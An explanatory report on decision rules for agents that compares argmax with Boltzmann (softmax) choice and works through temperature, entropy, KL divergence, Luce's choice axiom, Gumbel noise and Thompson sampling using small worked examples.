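# Energy and temperature in models of agents: what argmax decision rules leave out, and what adding them changes

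## The argmax model of an agent and what it leaves out

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that picks actions based on what it believes and wants, such as a shopper, a firm, a robot or a chess program. In most formal models, the agent holds beliefs in the form of probabilities, assigns a number called a utility to each possible outcome, and takes the action with the highest average utility. Mathematicians write that last step as "argmax", short for the argument (the input) at which a function reaches its maximum. The model leaves out graded randomness in choice, the work of finding the best action, and the fuel an agent needs to run. Researchers in several fields have added one or another of these, often under the names "temperature" and "energy", which they borrowed from physics and use in more than one sense.

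### Beliefs, utilities and the best action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard model with an umbrella. A walker can take it or leave it at home, and it will either rain or stay dry. The walk can end in three ways: dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with free hands. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and rates these outcomes 5, 0 and 10. To get the expected utility of an act $A$, multiply the utility of each outcome $o$ by its probability given the act, and add up:

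$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The argmax rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, with probability 1, so the walker takes the umbrella. (If several actions tie for first place, any of them will do.)

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the walker instead rates the same outcomes 4, 2 and 8, the order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker leaves it at home. But multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change any decision.

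In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) call this the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

### The case from coherence

The usual argument for choosing this way relies on what AI safety researchers call coherence theorems. The idea is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will, in some sequence of trades, give up something it wants and get nothing back. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the website Arbital, gives the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and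 one penny less. Decision theorists call such a strategy dominated, meaning that some other strategy, here keeping the first slice, does better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The pizza example shows only why an agent needs a consistent ranking. To explain the weighting by probability, the essay uses the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on gambles. Given a choice between one million dollars for certain and a 90% chance of five million, most people take the certain million. Given a choice between a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of five million, most take the five-million gamble. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss decides whether the person gets to play at all. If a switch selects the gamble and starts on the one million, a person with these preferences will pay a penny before the toss to move it to the five million.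 If the toss goes well, the same person will pay another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same prospects and saved two pennies.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the idea exact by proving that an agent's preferences over gambles match a ranking by expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z (transitivity). Mixing X and Y with the same chance of some third gamble does not change which of them it prefers (independence, which the Allais choices violate). No gamble is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity).

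Whether any of this proves that capable agents must maximise expected utility is disputed. *there are no coherence theorems*, a February 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about dominated strategies, and that the results which do concern them either constrain only beliefs or assume completeness. Completeness means that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a gap in their preferences rather than indifference, because the dollar would break indifference. No utility function can represent an agent with such gaps, but the agent can still avoid dominated strategies by never picking anything worse than an option it has already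 turned down. The objection looks right. The pizza diner still loses, but an agent that avoids such losses need not have preferences that a single number can represent.

These arguments concern which preferences an agent should have, not how much work it takes to find the best action. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* acknowledges that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems.

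### Policies, and why a fixed choice is enough

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. For example, a commuter might cycle with probability 1/2, take the bus with probability 1/4 and walk with probability 1/4 on dry mornings, and always take the bus on wet mornings. This policy has two situations and three actions.

Argmax is the special case in which one action gets all the probability. For a single agent that sees its situation fully, no rule gives higher expected utility, because putting probability on worse actions lowers the average. In the umbrella example, a walker who takes the umbrella with probability $p$ has an expected utility of $5p + 4(1-p) = 4 + p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Ortega and colleagues explain that the same holds for any number of actions. Expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so there is always a maximum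 at a corner, where a single action has probability 1.

The result carries over to long sequences of choices. The standard model of such sequences is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent observes the state of its world, acts, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) notes that an MDP with full observation always has an optimal deterministic policy, and that the value of any random policy interpolates between the values of deterministic ones.

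Partial observation is an exception. Suppose a robot without memory is in one of two rooms that look identical to its camera, with the door on the left in one and on the right in the other. The fixed rule "go left" never gets it out of the second room, whereas tossing a coin at each attempt gets it out of either room in two tries on average. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the best deterministic policy for an agent that reacts only to its current observation can be arbitrarily worse than the best random one. Games against opponents are another exception, because an opponent who spots a fixed pattern can exploit it, as in rock-paper-scissors.

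### Entropy and KL divergence

Two further quantities describe policies. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The commuter's dry-morning policy has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The wet-morning policy has an entropy of zero because the bus has probability 1, and every argmax policy without ties also has zero entropy. An even split over three actions has the maximum entropy for three actions, about 1.58 bits.

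The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ has moved from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

In models of choice, $Q$ is usually a default policy, what the agent would do without deliberating. Suppose the default is the commuter's dry-morning habits, which give the bus a probability of 1/4. A policy of always taking the bus then has a divergence of log₂ 4 = 2 bits from the default. Always cycling has a divergence of only 1 bit, because the default already gives it a probability of 1/2, and keeping the default has a divergence of zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the bus example makes it infinite, because the default includes cycling and the always-bus policy gives cycling zero probability. If the default is uniform over $n$ actions, the divergence is log $n$ minus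 the entropy of the new policy, so penalizing divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

### What is missing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory (2022) lists philosophers' objections involving infinite value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. These objections concern how an agent should rank its options. The omissions described below would remain even if everyone agreed on the ranking.

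Argmax leaves out graded randomness in choice. An agent that values two actions at 10 and 9.99 always takes the first under argmax, but switches entirely to the second if the second's value rises by 0.02. A gap of 0.01 makes the choice as certain as a gap of 1,000 would. Ortega and colleagues remark that this is a stringent account of behaviour, since an ordinary preference may be only a tendency to choose one thing over another. The common replacement is the Boltzmann rule, or softmax, which gives every action some chance and better actions a higher one. A temperature $T$ sets how much higher.

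The argmax model leaves out the effort of deliberating. To apply it literally, an agent has to evaluate every action or know enough about the problem to skip some. Ortega and colleagues give the example of looking for the longest straw. With a handful of straws, one can measure them all, but with an enormous jumbled heap, it is better to pull out straws at random until one is long enough. Formally, both are the same argmax problem. Subtracting a penalty for the effort of evaluating each option from its utility doesn't solve this, because the agent then has to maximise a new quantity over the same heap, which also takes effort.

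The standard argmax model has no physical energy budget, although a robot has a battery, an animal has to eat, and a computer draws current while it compares options. A modeller can add a battery level to the states and a penalty for running flat to the utilities, but the model does not require either. A Markov decision process (MDP) in which a robot climbs stairs forever on one charge is well formed. One comment under *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, a forum essay from August 2024, complains that the usual toy models, including MDPs, do not have conservation of energy.

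The essay's main proposal is that an agent's model of the world should prioritize large flows of energy over whatever carries the most information. Argmax doesn't help an agent decide what to model, because it applies only once the agent has a model.

### Two senses of energy, two of temperature

In much of the mathematics, "energy" is utility with the sign reversed. Ortega and colleagues describe it this way in a footnote. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, define the energy of an action as minus its value, divided by a temperature parameter. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, use the word more loosely for a score that is low when two things go together (snow and slow driving) and high when they do not. They note that these scores have arbitrary units, which makes it hard to combine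 separately trained models. Picking the answer with the lowest energy is the same as applying the argmax rule to negative energy. A model can therefore use "energy" in this sense and still lack everything on the list above.

In one machine, "energy" can mean both the physical quantity measured in joules and a quantity that the agent computes. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which a fixed module computes the agent's "intrinsic energy", meaning its discomfort at that moment. A low battery is one of the things that may raise it, so intrinsic energy can rise as the battery's physical energy falls.

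Temperature also has two meanings. In a choice rule, $T$ is measured in units of utility. The rule approaches argmax as $T$ nears zero and makes all actions nearly equally likely when $T$ is very large. Many authors prefer to use the inverse temperature, β = 1/$T$. Physical temperature, measured in kelvins, governs how heat spreads a system over its possible states. The two share a name because their formulas have the same form, but raising $T$ in a program's choice rule does not make its processor hotter.

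This report uses separate terms for two senses of "free energy." *Decision free energy* is expected utility minus $T$ times the KL divergence from the default policy, measured in units of utility. *Physical free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can do work, measured in joules.

A model can add one of the missing pieces without the others. An agent can compute every utility in full and then choose at random with weighted probabilities, which saves no effort. Another can consider only the first ten options on a list and take the best, which saves effort without any temperature. A delivery robot that plans around its battery level can still follow argmax exactly, and so can an agent that models hurricanes and ignores ripples. So evidence that random choice helps with some task is not evidence that an agent needs an energy budget.

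### Three actions worth 10, 9 and 5

A small example is enough to show most of the differences. An agent has three actions, A, B and C, with expected utilities of 10, 9 and 5. It knows these values, it chooses once, and its default policy is an even split. Under argmax it takes A, and it would do the same if B were worth 9.99 or minus 1,000. Here is that policy beside the default and a compromise between them:

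| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utility | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the default (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 8.0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 9.2 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 1.58 |

The compromise gains 1.2 units of utility over the default with a move of 0.29 bits. Gaining the last 0.8 units takes another 1.30 bits. The argmax choice depends only on the column of expected utilities.

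## What temperature does to a single choice

Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(utility / $T$). In full, the probability of an action $a$ is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{EU(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{EU(b)/T}}$$

The sum runs over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that softmax would properly be called "softargmax", since it smooths the choice of the best option, not that option's value.

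### Three actions at different temperatures

Take the actions A, B and C again, worth 10, 9 and 5, and set $T$ to 1. Subtracting 10 from every utility makes the arithmetic easier and changes nothing, because it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The utilities become 0, −1 and −5, and their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.007. These add up to 1.375. Dividing each by the total gives A a probability of about 73%, B 27% and C 0.5%. The same steps at other temperatures give:

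| $T$ | A | B | C | Expected utility | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0% | 10.0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 9.7 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 8.8 | 1.48 |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.0 | 1.58 |

The formula divides by zero at $T = 0$, so argmax is the rule's limit as $T$ shrinks to zero. If several actions tie for first place, they share the probability equally in that limit.

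The odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their utilities, divided by the temperature:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = e^{(EU(a)-EU(b))/T}$$

A gap equal to $T$ makes the better action about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. A gap of 2.3$T$ makes it ten times as likely, and a gap of 4.6$T$ a hundred times.

Expected utility falls with each row of the table. Pitis proves that raising the temperature never raises the average return, whether the agent makes one choice or a long sequence of them. The case for a positive temperature must therefore rest on something other than average return, such as how people and animals actually choose or what an agent still has to learn.

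### Near-ties and costly mistakes

When two actions are worth 10 and 9.99, raising the second value by 0.02 makes argmax switch entirely to the second action. Under the Boltzmann rule at $T = 1$, the same change raises that action's probability only from 49.75% to 50.25%.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that if no utility changes by more than $\delta$, no Boltzmann probability changes by more than $\delta/(2T)$. This is the smallest bound that holds in every case, and argmax has no such bound. When only one action's utility changes, the slope of its probability $p$ is $p(1-p)/T$. For A at $T = 1$ that is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2, so raising A's utility by 0.1 adds about two percentage points to its probability. The slope is largest at even odds and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain.

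In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Gavin describes how argmax's sudden reversals can waste people's time when a community ranks charitable causes and everyone works on the top one. If the two leading causes are close, small pieces of news make people switch back and forth between them, and some have lost years this way. Gavin recommends dividing people among causes by something like softmax, starting at a high temperature and lowering it as the community learns more.

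This remedy depends on reading the probabilities as shares of a group. One person who drew a new career from a Boltzmann rule every month would switch far more often than someone following argmax. Gavin also concedes that argmax can work if it is used to choose how to divide the community among causes, instead of to choose a single cause. That concession seems to answer most of the objection to argmax. Crowding and what people lose by switching are facts about outcomes, so a full set of utilities would already include them.

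Argmax allows no mistakes, so it cannot represent small mistakes as likelier than large ones. At $T = 1$, the agent in the example makes the one-point mistake of taking B 27% of the time and the five-point mistake of taking C only 0.5% of the time. Taking B lowers its average utility by 0.27 units, and taking C lowers it by only 0.02. With just two actions, the average loss never exceeds about 0.28$T$, however bad the worse action is, because as the gap between them widens, the chance of taking the worse one eventually falls faster than the loss from taking it grows.

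People's mistakes follow a similar pattern. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024), in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, review experiments in which people who face the same pair of gambles several times often choose differently. They are less consistent, and usually slower, when the two gambles are close in value. In a made-up example from the review, people choose gamble A over B 99 times out of 100 in one pair and 51 times in another. An argmax model can only predict A both times, so it cannot distinguish a strong preference from a near-tie.

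### The scale of utility

Unlike an argmax choice, a Boltzmann choice changes when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number. If A, B and C are worth 20, 18 and 10 instead of 10, 9 and 5, their probabilities at $T = 1$ become 88%, 12% and 0.004%. Keeping the original utilities and halving the temperature to 0.5 gives the same probabilities, because the formula depends only on the ratio of utility to temperature.

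An observer who sees only choices can therefore recover the product of the inverse temperature β and the scale of utility, but not either one separately. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the scale. If utilities are in dollars, $T = 1$ means one dollar, and it makes sense to ask whether that is too high. When training a language model on learned rewards, it is enough to tune either the size of the rewards or the temperature, rather than searching over both.

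Laboratories often measure how strongly mice prefer sugar water to plain water, and read a weaker preference as anhedonia, a loss of pleasure that is a common sign of depression. Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, gave 25 mice both bottles for 12 hours and fitted models to each choice. Their chosen model sets the value of water at 1 and estimates the value of sucrose. They also wanted to estimate β, but they could not distinguish a mouse that liked sucrose less from one that chose more randomly by fitting the model, so they fixed β at 1.

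Suppose that, once it has finished learning, a mouse values sucrose at 3 and the other bottle at 1. Under a softmax rule with the inverse temperature β at 1, it goes to the sucrose bottle 88% of the time. If that figure drops to 73%, the value of sucrose may have fallen to 2, or β may have fallen to 0.5 with the value still at 3.

Verharen and colleagues found that weeks of mild stress lowered the estimated value of sucrose in male mice. More random behaviour would explain the choices just as well. But the stressed males also took fewer licks per visit to the sucrose bottle, relative to the water bottle. That measure does not depend on the softmax formula, so it makes a real loss of liking more plausible.

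### The number of options

Suppose an agent has one action worth 10 and a thousand others worth 5 each. Argmax picks the best action. Under the Boltzmann rule at $T = 1$, the best action is about 148 times as likely as any single alternative, but there are a thousand alternatives, so the agent picks the best action only 13% of the time. With just one alternative, the agent would pick the best action more than 99% of the time.

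For one good action against $n$ equally bad ones, with a gap of $g$ between them, the probability of the good action is

$$\pi(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-g/T}}$$

The probability of the good action equals one half when $T = g/\ln n$, which here is 5/ln 1000, or about 0.72. The agent usually takes the good action below this temperature and a bad one above it. At $T = 0.5$, the good action has a probability of 96%. Because the crossover temperature depends on the logarithm of the number of alternatives, going from a thousand alternatives to a million only halves it, to 0.36.

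*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, includes a proof that a softmax comes close to picking a single winner when the temperature is low relative to the gap between the two highest scores. How low it must be depends, in the worst case, on the same logarithm, that of the number of options.

Physicists would recognise this as a trade-off between energy and entropy. In a physical system at a steady temperature, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, which is the Boltzmann rule with energy in place of negative utility. Water molecules have less energy in ice, but there are vastly more ways to arrange them as a liquid. The energy difference outweighs the number of arrangements when it is cold, so water freezes, but not when it is warm.

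In the example, the thousand bad actions together have the same weight as a single action worth $5 + T \ln 1000$, where the logarithm is the entropy, in nats, of an even split over a thousand actions. This equivalent value is 11.9 at $T = 1$, so the group outweighs the good action, but at $T = 0.5$ it falls to 8.5 and the group has less weight than the good action.

Veličković and colleagues prove more generally that if the temperature is fixed and all scores stay within a fixed range, every option's share, even the best one's, must shrink roughly as 1/$n$ as the number of options $n$ grows. They studied attention, the part of a language model that uses softmax to spread weight over the words of its input. They trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weight spread towards an even split as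 they doubled the set size.

They also measured the range of scores in Google's language model Gemma 2B on a piece of code about 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. The average range was 5.7. At that range, no token can get more than about 7% of the weight.

Lowering the temperature makes the choice sharp again, but this helps only if the best option has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues warn that setting the temperature to zero in a trained network can reduce its accuracy, because on large inputs the wrong item sometimes scores highest.

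The effect also depends on how a modeller counts options, since listing one action twice under different names gives it a larger share.

### Other kinds of random choice

The Boltzmann rule is easy to confuse with other random choice rules, the simplest of which is ε-greedy. An ε-greedy agent takes the action it rates highest with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly from all actions. With ε = 0.405, it takes A 73% of the time, the same as the Boltzmann rule at $T = 1$. But it takes B and C 13.5% of the time each, although C is a far worse mistake. On average it loses 0.81 units of utility compared with argmax, while the Boltzmann rule loses 0.29. As with argmax, the probabilities of A and B swap abruptly when B's value passes A's.

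Spiliopoulos and Hertwig cite several comparisons of models of human choice, and in each, errors that depend on value fit better than a fixed error rate. Verharen and colleagues found a similar result in mice. They fitted twelve models, half with softmax and half with ε-greedy choice, and the best one used softmax.

Thompson sampling is a way to act while still learning. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draws one value for each action from it, and takes the action with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that each either succeed or fail. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each and is confident that they succeed about 60% and 40% of the time. It has tried the third only a few times, so its estimate of 40% for that action could easily be wrong.

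The three actions have estimated values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. A Boltzmann rule applied to these estimates gives the second and third actions equal probabilities at every temperature, and so does ε-greedy choice. Thompson sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%, because the second is almost certainly not the best, while the third might be.

The randomness of Thompson sampling comes from the agent's uncertainty, so it disappears as the agent learns. The table compares the rules for an agent that already knows all its utilities.

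| Rule | A, B, C worth 10, 9, 5 | A, B, C worth 20, 18, 10 | Chance of taking one action worth 10 over 1,000 worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Boltzmann, $T$ = 1 | 73%, 27%, 0.5% | 88%, 12%, 0.004% | 13% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.405 | 73%, 13.5%, 13.5% | 73%, 13.5%, 13.5% | 60% |
| Thompson sampling | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% |

With only two actions and normally distributed beliefs about their values, Thompson sampling behaves much like a Boltzmann rule. In the formula that *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives, the chance of taking the first action depends on the gap between the two estimates divided by their combined uncertainty. If the estimates are one unit apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, the agent takes the action with the higher estimate 76% of the time. With standard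 deviations of 0.5, it does so 92% of the time. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the choice more random, as a higher temperature would. Unlike with a fixed temperature, however, doubling the utilities leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the uncertainty doubles too.

Thompson sampling and a Boltzmann rule are no longer alike when there are three actions. In an example from Pitis, action $a$ is worth 2 or 5 and action $b$ is worth 0 or 4, with both values equally likely in each case. Thompson sampling picks $a$ three times as often as $b$. Adding a third action worth exactly 3 lowers this to twice as often. Under a Boltzmann rule, adding an action never changes the odds between the others.

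An agent that learns from its own choices can do much worse if it ignores uncertainty. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that repeatedly picks among a few options by applying the Boltzmann rule to its average results so far, while β rises over time. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing. The agent may never try the better option again if that option gives nothing at first and β rises too quickly. If β rises too slowly, the agent keeps choosing the worse option even after it has enough results to tell which option is better.

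A schedule can avoid both problems, but setting it requires knowing the gap between the options in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the standard Boltzmann rule is no better than ε-greedy choice at limiting such losses. They propose giving each option its own amount of randomness, which shrinks as the agent tries that option more often.

This result is for a small number of options. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* that a Boltzmann rule with a suitably rising β does nearly as well as any method can when there are many options and plenty of them are close to the best. If the agent misses the option with the best record, it usually picks another good one. In the example with a thousand alternatives, the harm therefore came from all of them being bad, not from their number.

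People seem to mix these rules. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* uses a model that combines Thompson sampling with ε-greedy errors and a bonus for unfamiliar options. In earlier work on the same task, that combination predicted people's choices better than models built on softmax.

Game theorists call deliberate randomising against an opponent a mixed strategy. Its probabilities need not follow the player's own payoffs. Suppose Ann and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins 3 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Bob wins 1 if the choices differ. The only stable plan is for Ann to choose heads half the time and Bob a quarter of the time. Raising Ann's prize for heads would change Bob's probabilities but not hers. When Ann chooses heads half the time, Bob's two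 choices earn him the same on average, so a Boltzmann rule would make him choose each half the time at any temperature. Ann could then profit by always choosing heads.

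## Why the exponential formula, and whether it conflicts with expected utility

Many rules make better actions more likely than worse ones. An agent could choose in proportion to utility, which would give actions A, B and C, with utilities of 10, 9 and 5, probabilities of 42%, 38% and 21%. Or it could add normally distributed noise to each utility and choose the action with the highest total. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have each found premises that, among these rules, only the Boltzmann rule satisfies. It is a separate question whether an agent that accepts those premises can also accept expected utility theory, which requires it to choose A every time.

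### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For example, a diner who picks fish twice as often as chicken should still do so after the restaurant adds a vegetarian dish.

ε-greedy choice breaks this condition. With ε = 0.405, the agent takes A 5.4 times as often as B while C is available, and only 3.9 times as often once C is gone.

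Luce proved that choices satisfy the condition if and only if each option can be assigned a positive number $v$ such that its probability of being chosen from a menu is its $v$ divided by the sum of the $v$'s on that menu. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates the result for experiments that cover every possible menu and in which no probability is zero or one. Real data rarely cover every menu. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, extend the result to any collection of menus and allow zero probabilities.

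Luce's condition alone does not imply the exponential formula, because choosing in proportion to utility also satisfies it, with $v$ equal to 10, 9 and 5. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, yet adding 100 to every utility would make those probabilities nearly equal. Pitis therefore uses a stronger version, in which the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their utilities.

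### Why three actions force an exponential

Write $\psi(d)$ for the odds of one action over another when its utility is higher by $d$. A is worth 1 more than B, B is worth 4 more than C, and A is worth 5 more than C. Odds within one menu multiply: if A is three times as likely as B, and B is ten times as likely as C, then A is thirty times as likely as C. So $\psi(1)\,\psi(4) = \psi(5)$, and the same argument works for any two gaps:

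$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

It follows that $\psi(2)$ is the square of $\psi(1)$, $\psi(3)$ is its cube, and $\psi(1/2)$ is its square root. In general, $\psi(d)$ is $\psi(1)$ raised to the power $d$ for every fraction $d$. If better actions always get higher probability, $\psi$ increases with $d$, so the same formula must hold for every real number $d$. Writing $\psi(1)$ as $e^{1/T}$ gives $\psi(d) = e^{d/T}$, which is the Boltzmann rule.

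With only two actions there is a single gap, so there are no odds to multiply. The only requirement is that the odds of A over B are the inverse of the odds of B over A, and many formulas meet it. For example, a rule based on the normal distribution might choose the better of two actions 84% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% of the time when the gap is 2, which gives odds of about 5.3 to 1 and 43 to 1. This rule works for pairs, but it contradicts itself on a menu of three actions worth 2, 1 and 0. The first action would have to be 28 times as likely as the last, from multiplying the odds for the two gaps of 1, and also 43 times as likely, from the odds for a gap of 2.

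This gap matters in practice because developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers at a time, and Pitis points out that IIA does not imply the exponential formula in that setting.

### Noise with the right shape

A second derivation starts from a model of how people choose, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed value, a random fluctuation disturbs that value each time a person considers the option, and the person picks whichever option seems best at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations were normally distributed, but allowed that another distribution might fit better.

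The distribution that produces the Boltzmann rule is the Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution. The chance that a standard Gumbel fluctuation is at most $x$ is

$$F(x) = e^{-e^{-x}}$$

Holman and Marley found the connection, and Yellott's proof amounts to a race between alarm clocks. A Gumbel fluctuation is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, in which the alarm's chance of ringing in the next moment is the same however long the wait has been. Adding a Gumbel fluctuation to each utility and taking the option with the highest total is therefore the same as giving each option a clock and taking the option whose clock rings first. An option with utility $u$ has a clock with an average rate of $e^u$. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann rule at $T = 1$. Multiplying the fluctuations by $T$ gives the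 rule for other temperatures.

Yellott also showed that for menus of three options, only the Gumbel distribution gives these probabilities, provided that the fluctuations are independent and have the same distribution for every option. For pairs of options, some other distributions give exactly the same probabilities. The economist Daniel McFadden had published a proof in 1974 that needed an additional assumption about the noise.

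Yellott's paper includes a more intuitive premise that leads to the same result. Suppose someone can have one drink from a tray with a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk. A second tray has ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same for both trays. Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. If the noise has a fixed upper limit, for instance, then on a big enough tray at least one serving of each drink gets noise close to that limit, and the person almost always takes the drink with the highest underlying value.

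The premise about noise is stronger than it looks. Luce proved that if people name their favourite by taking the highest of these fluctuating values, and their least favourite by taking the lowest, the two sets of choices cannot both satisfy the choice axiom unless all the options are equally good. Yellott explains that the Gumbel distribution has a longer tail above than below, so reversing it gives a different distribution.

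McFadden applied the theory in economics, where the randomness need not come from mistakes. In an article for ACCESS Magazine, he recalls building on Thurstone and Luce, among others, to model a population whose varied tastes lead people to switch between alternatives at different tipping points. Each person may follow argmax exactly, and the probabilities then describe what an analyst who cannot see individual tastes should expect. If those tastes are Gumbel-distributed, the population's choices have the same probabilities as those of one person following a Boltzmann rule.

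### The conflict with independence

Neither derivation gives the agent a reason to randomise, and randomising still lowers its average utility. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule can even do worse when it gains an option. At $T = 1$, it gets 10 if only A is available, but its average falls to 9.73 if B becomes available.

A common way around this is to count randomness as a benefit. The value of being at a choice then becomes expected utility plus a bonus of $T$ times the entropy, measured in nats. The Boltzmann rule is the policy that makes this total as large as possible, and the maximum is

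$$V = T \ln \sum_a e^{EU(a)/T}$$

For A, B and C at $T = 1$, the expected utility is 9.71 and the bonus is 0.61, for a total of 10.32. Adding options can no longer reduce the total.

The bonus violates the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Independence implies that a gamble is worth the weighted average of its outcomes, so a gamble that yields A, B and C with the agent's choice probabilities is worth 9.71. The agent values making the choice at 10.32, which is more than it values A, even though the choice can only end in A or something worse.

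Pitis tries to remove the contradiction by separating chance, which is randomness in the world such as rain or a die roll, from choice, which is randomness in the agent's own actions. Pitis applies independence to chance gambles, in which nature picks among fixed plans. At points where the agent chooses, Pitis replaces independence with IIA and monotonicity, the condition that better actions are strictly more likely and that improving an action never makes the whole menu worse.

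Pitis proves that an agent who meets these premises, is consistent over time and has at least three actions to choose from must follow a Boltzmann rule and value each choice by the formula above. Using that value for every later choice in a sequence gives the soft Bellman equation. The entropy bonus is the extra value of choosing for oneself, compared with having an outside random process select an action with the same probabilities. In the example, it is 0.61 units.

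The theorem assumes two versions of IIA, one for the policy and one for the value. The second, Value IIA, requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. The table shows these losses at $T = 1$.

| Action removed | Its probability | Value of the remaining menu | Loss with the bonus | Loss under argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5% | 10.31 | 0.005 | 0 |
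| B | 27% | 10.01 | 0.31 | 0 |
| A | 73% | 9.02 | 1.30 | 1 |

The loss from removing an action $a$ is always $-T\ln(1-\pi(a))$, so it is 0.69$T$ for an action that the agent takes half the time, whatever else is on the menu. A plain average fails this test because removing one of a set of equally good actions leaves the average unchanged, whether that action's probability was a half or a tenth.

Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which much of the derivation depends, and shows that another condition can replace it. Under that condition, if the utility of an action rises slightly, the value of the menu must rise by that amount times the action's probability. Luce's argument has already fixed the policy, and either condition links the value of the menu to that policy in a way that implies the entropy bonus.

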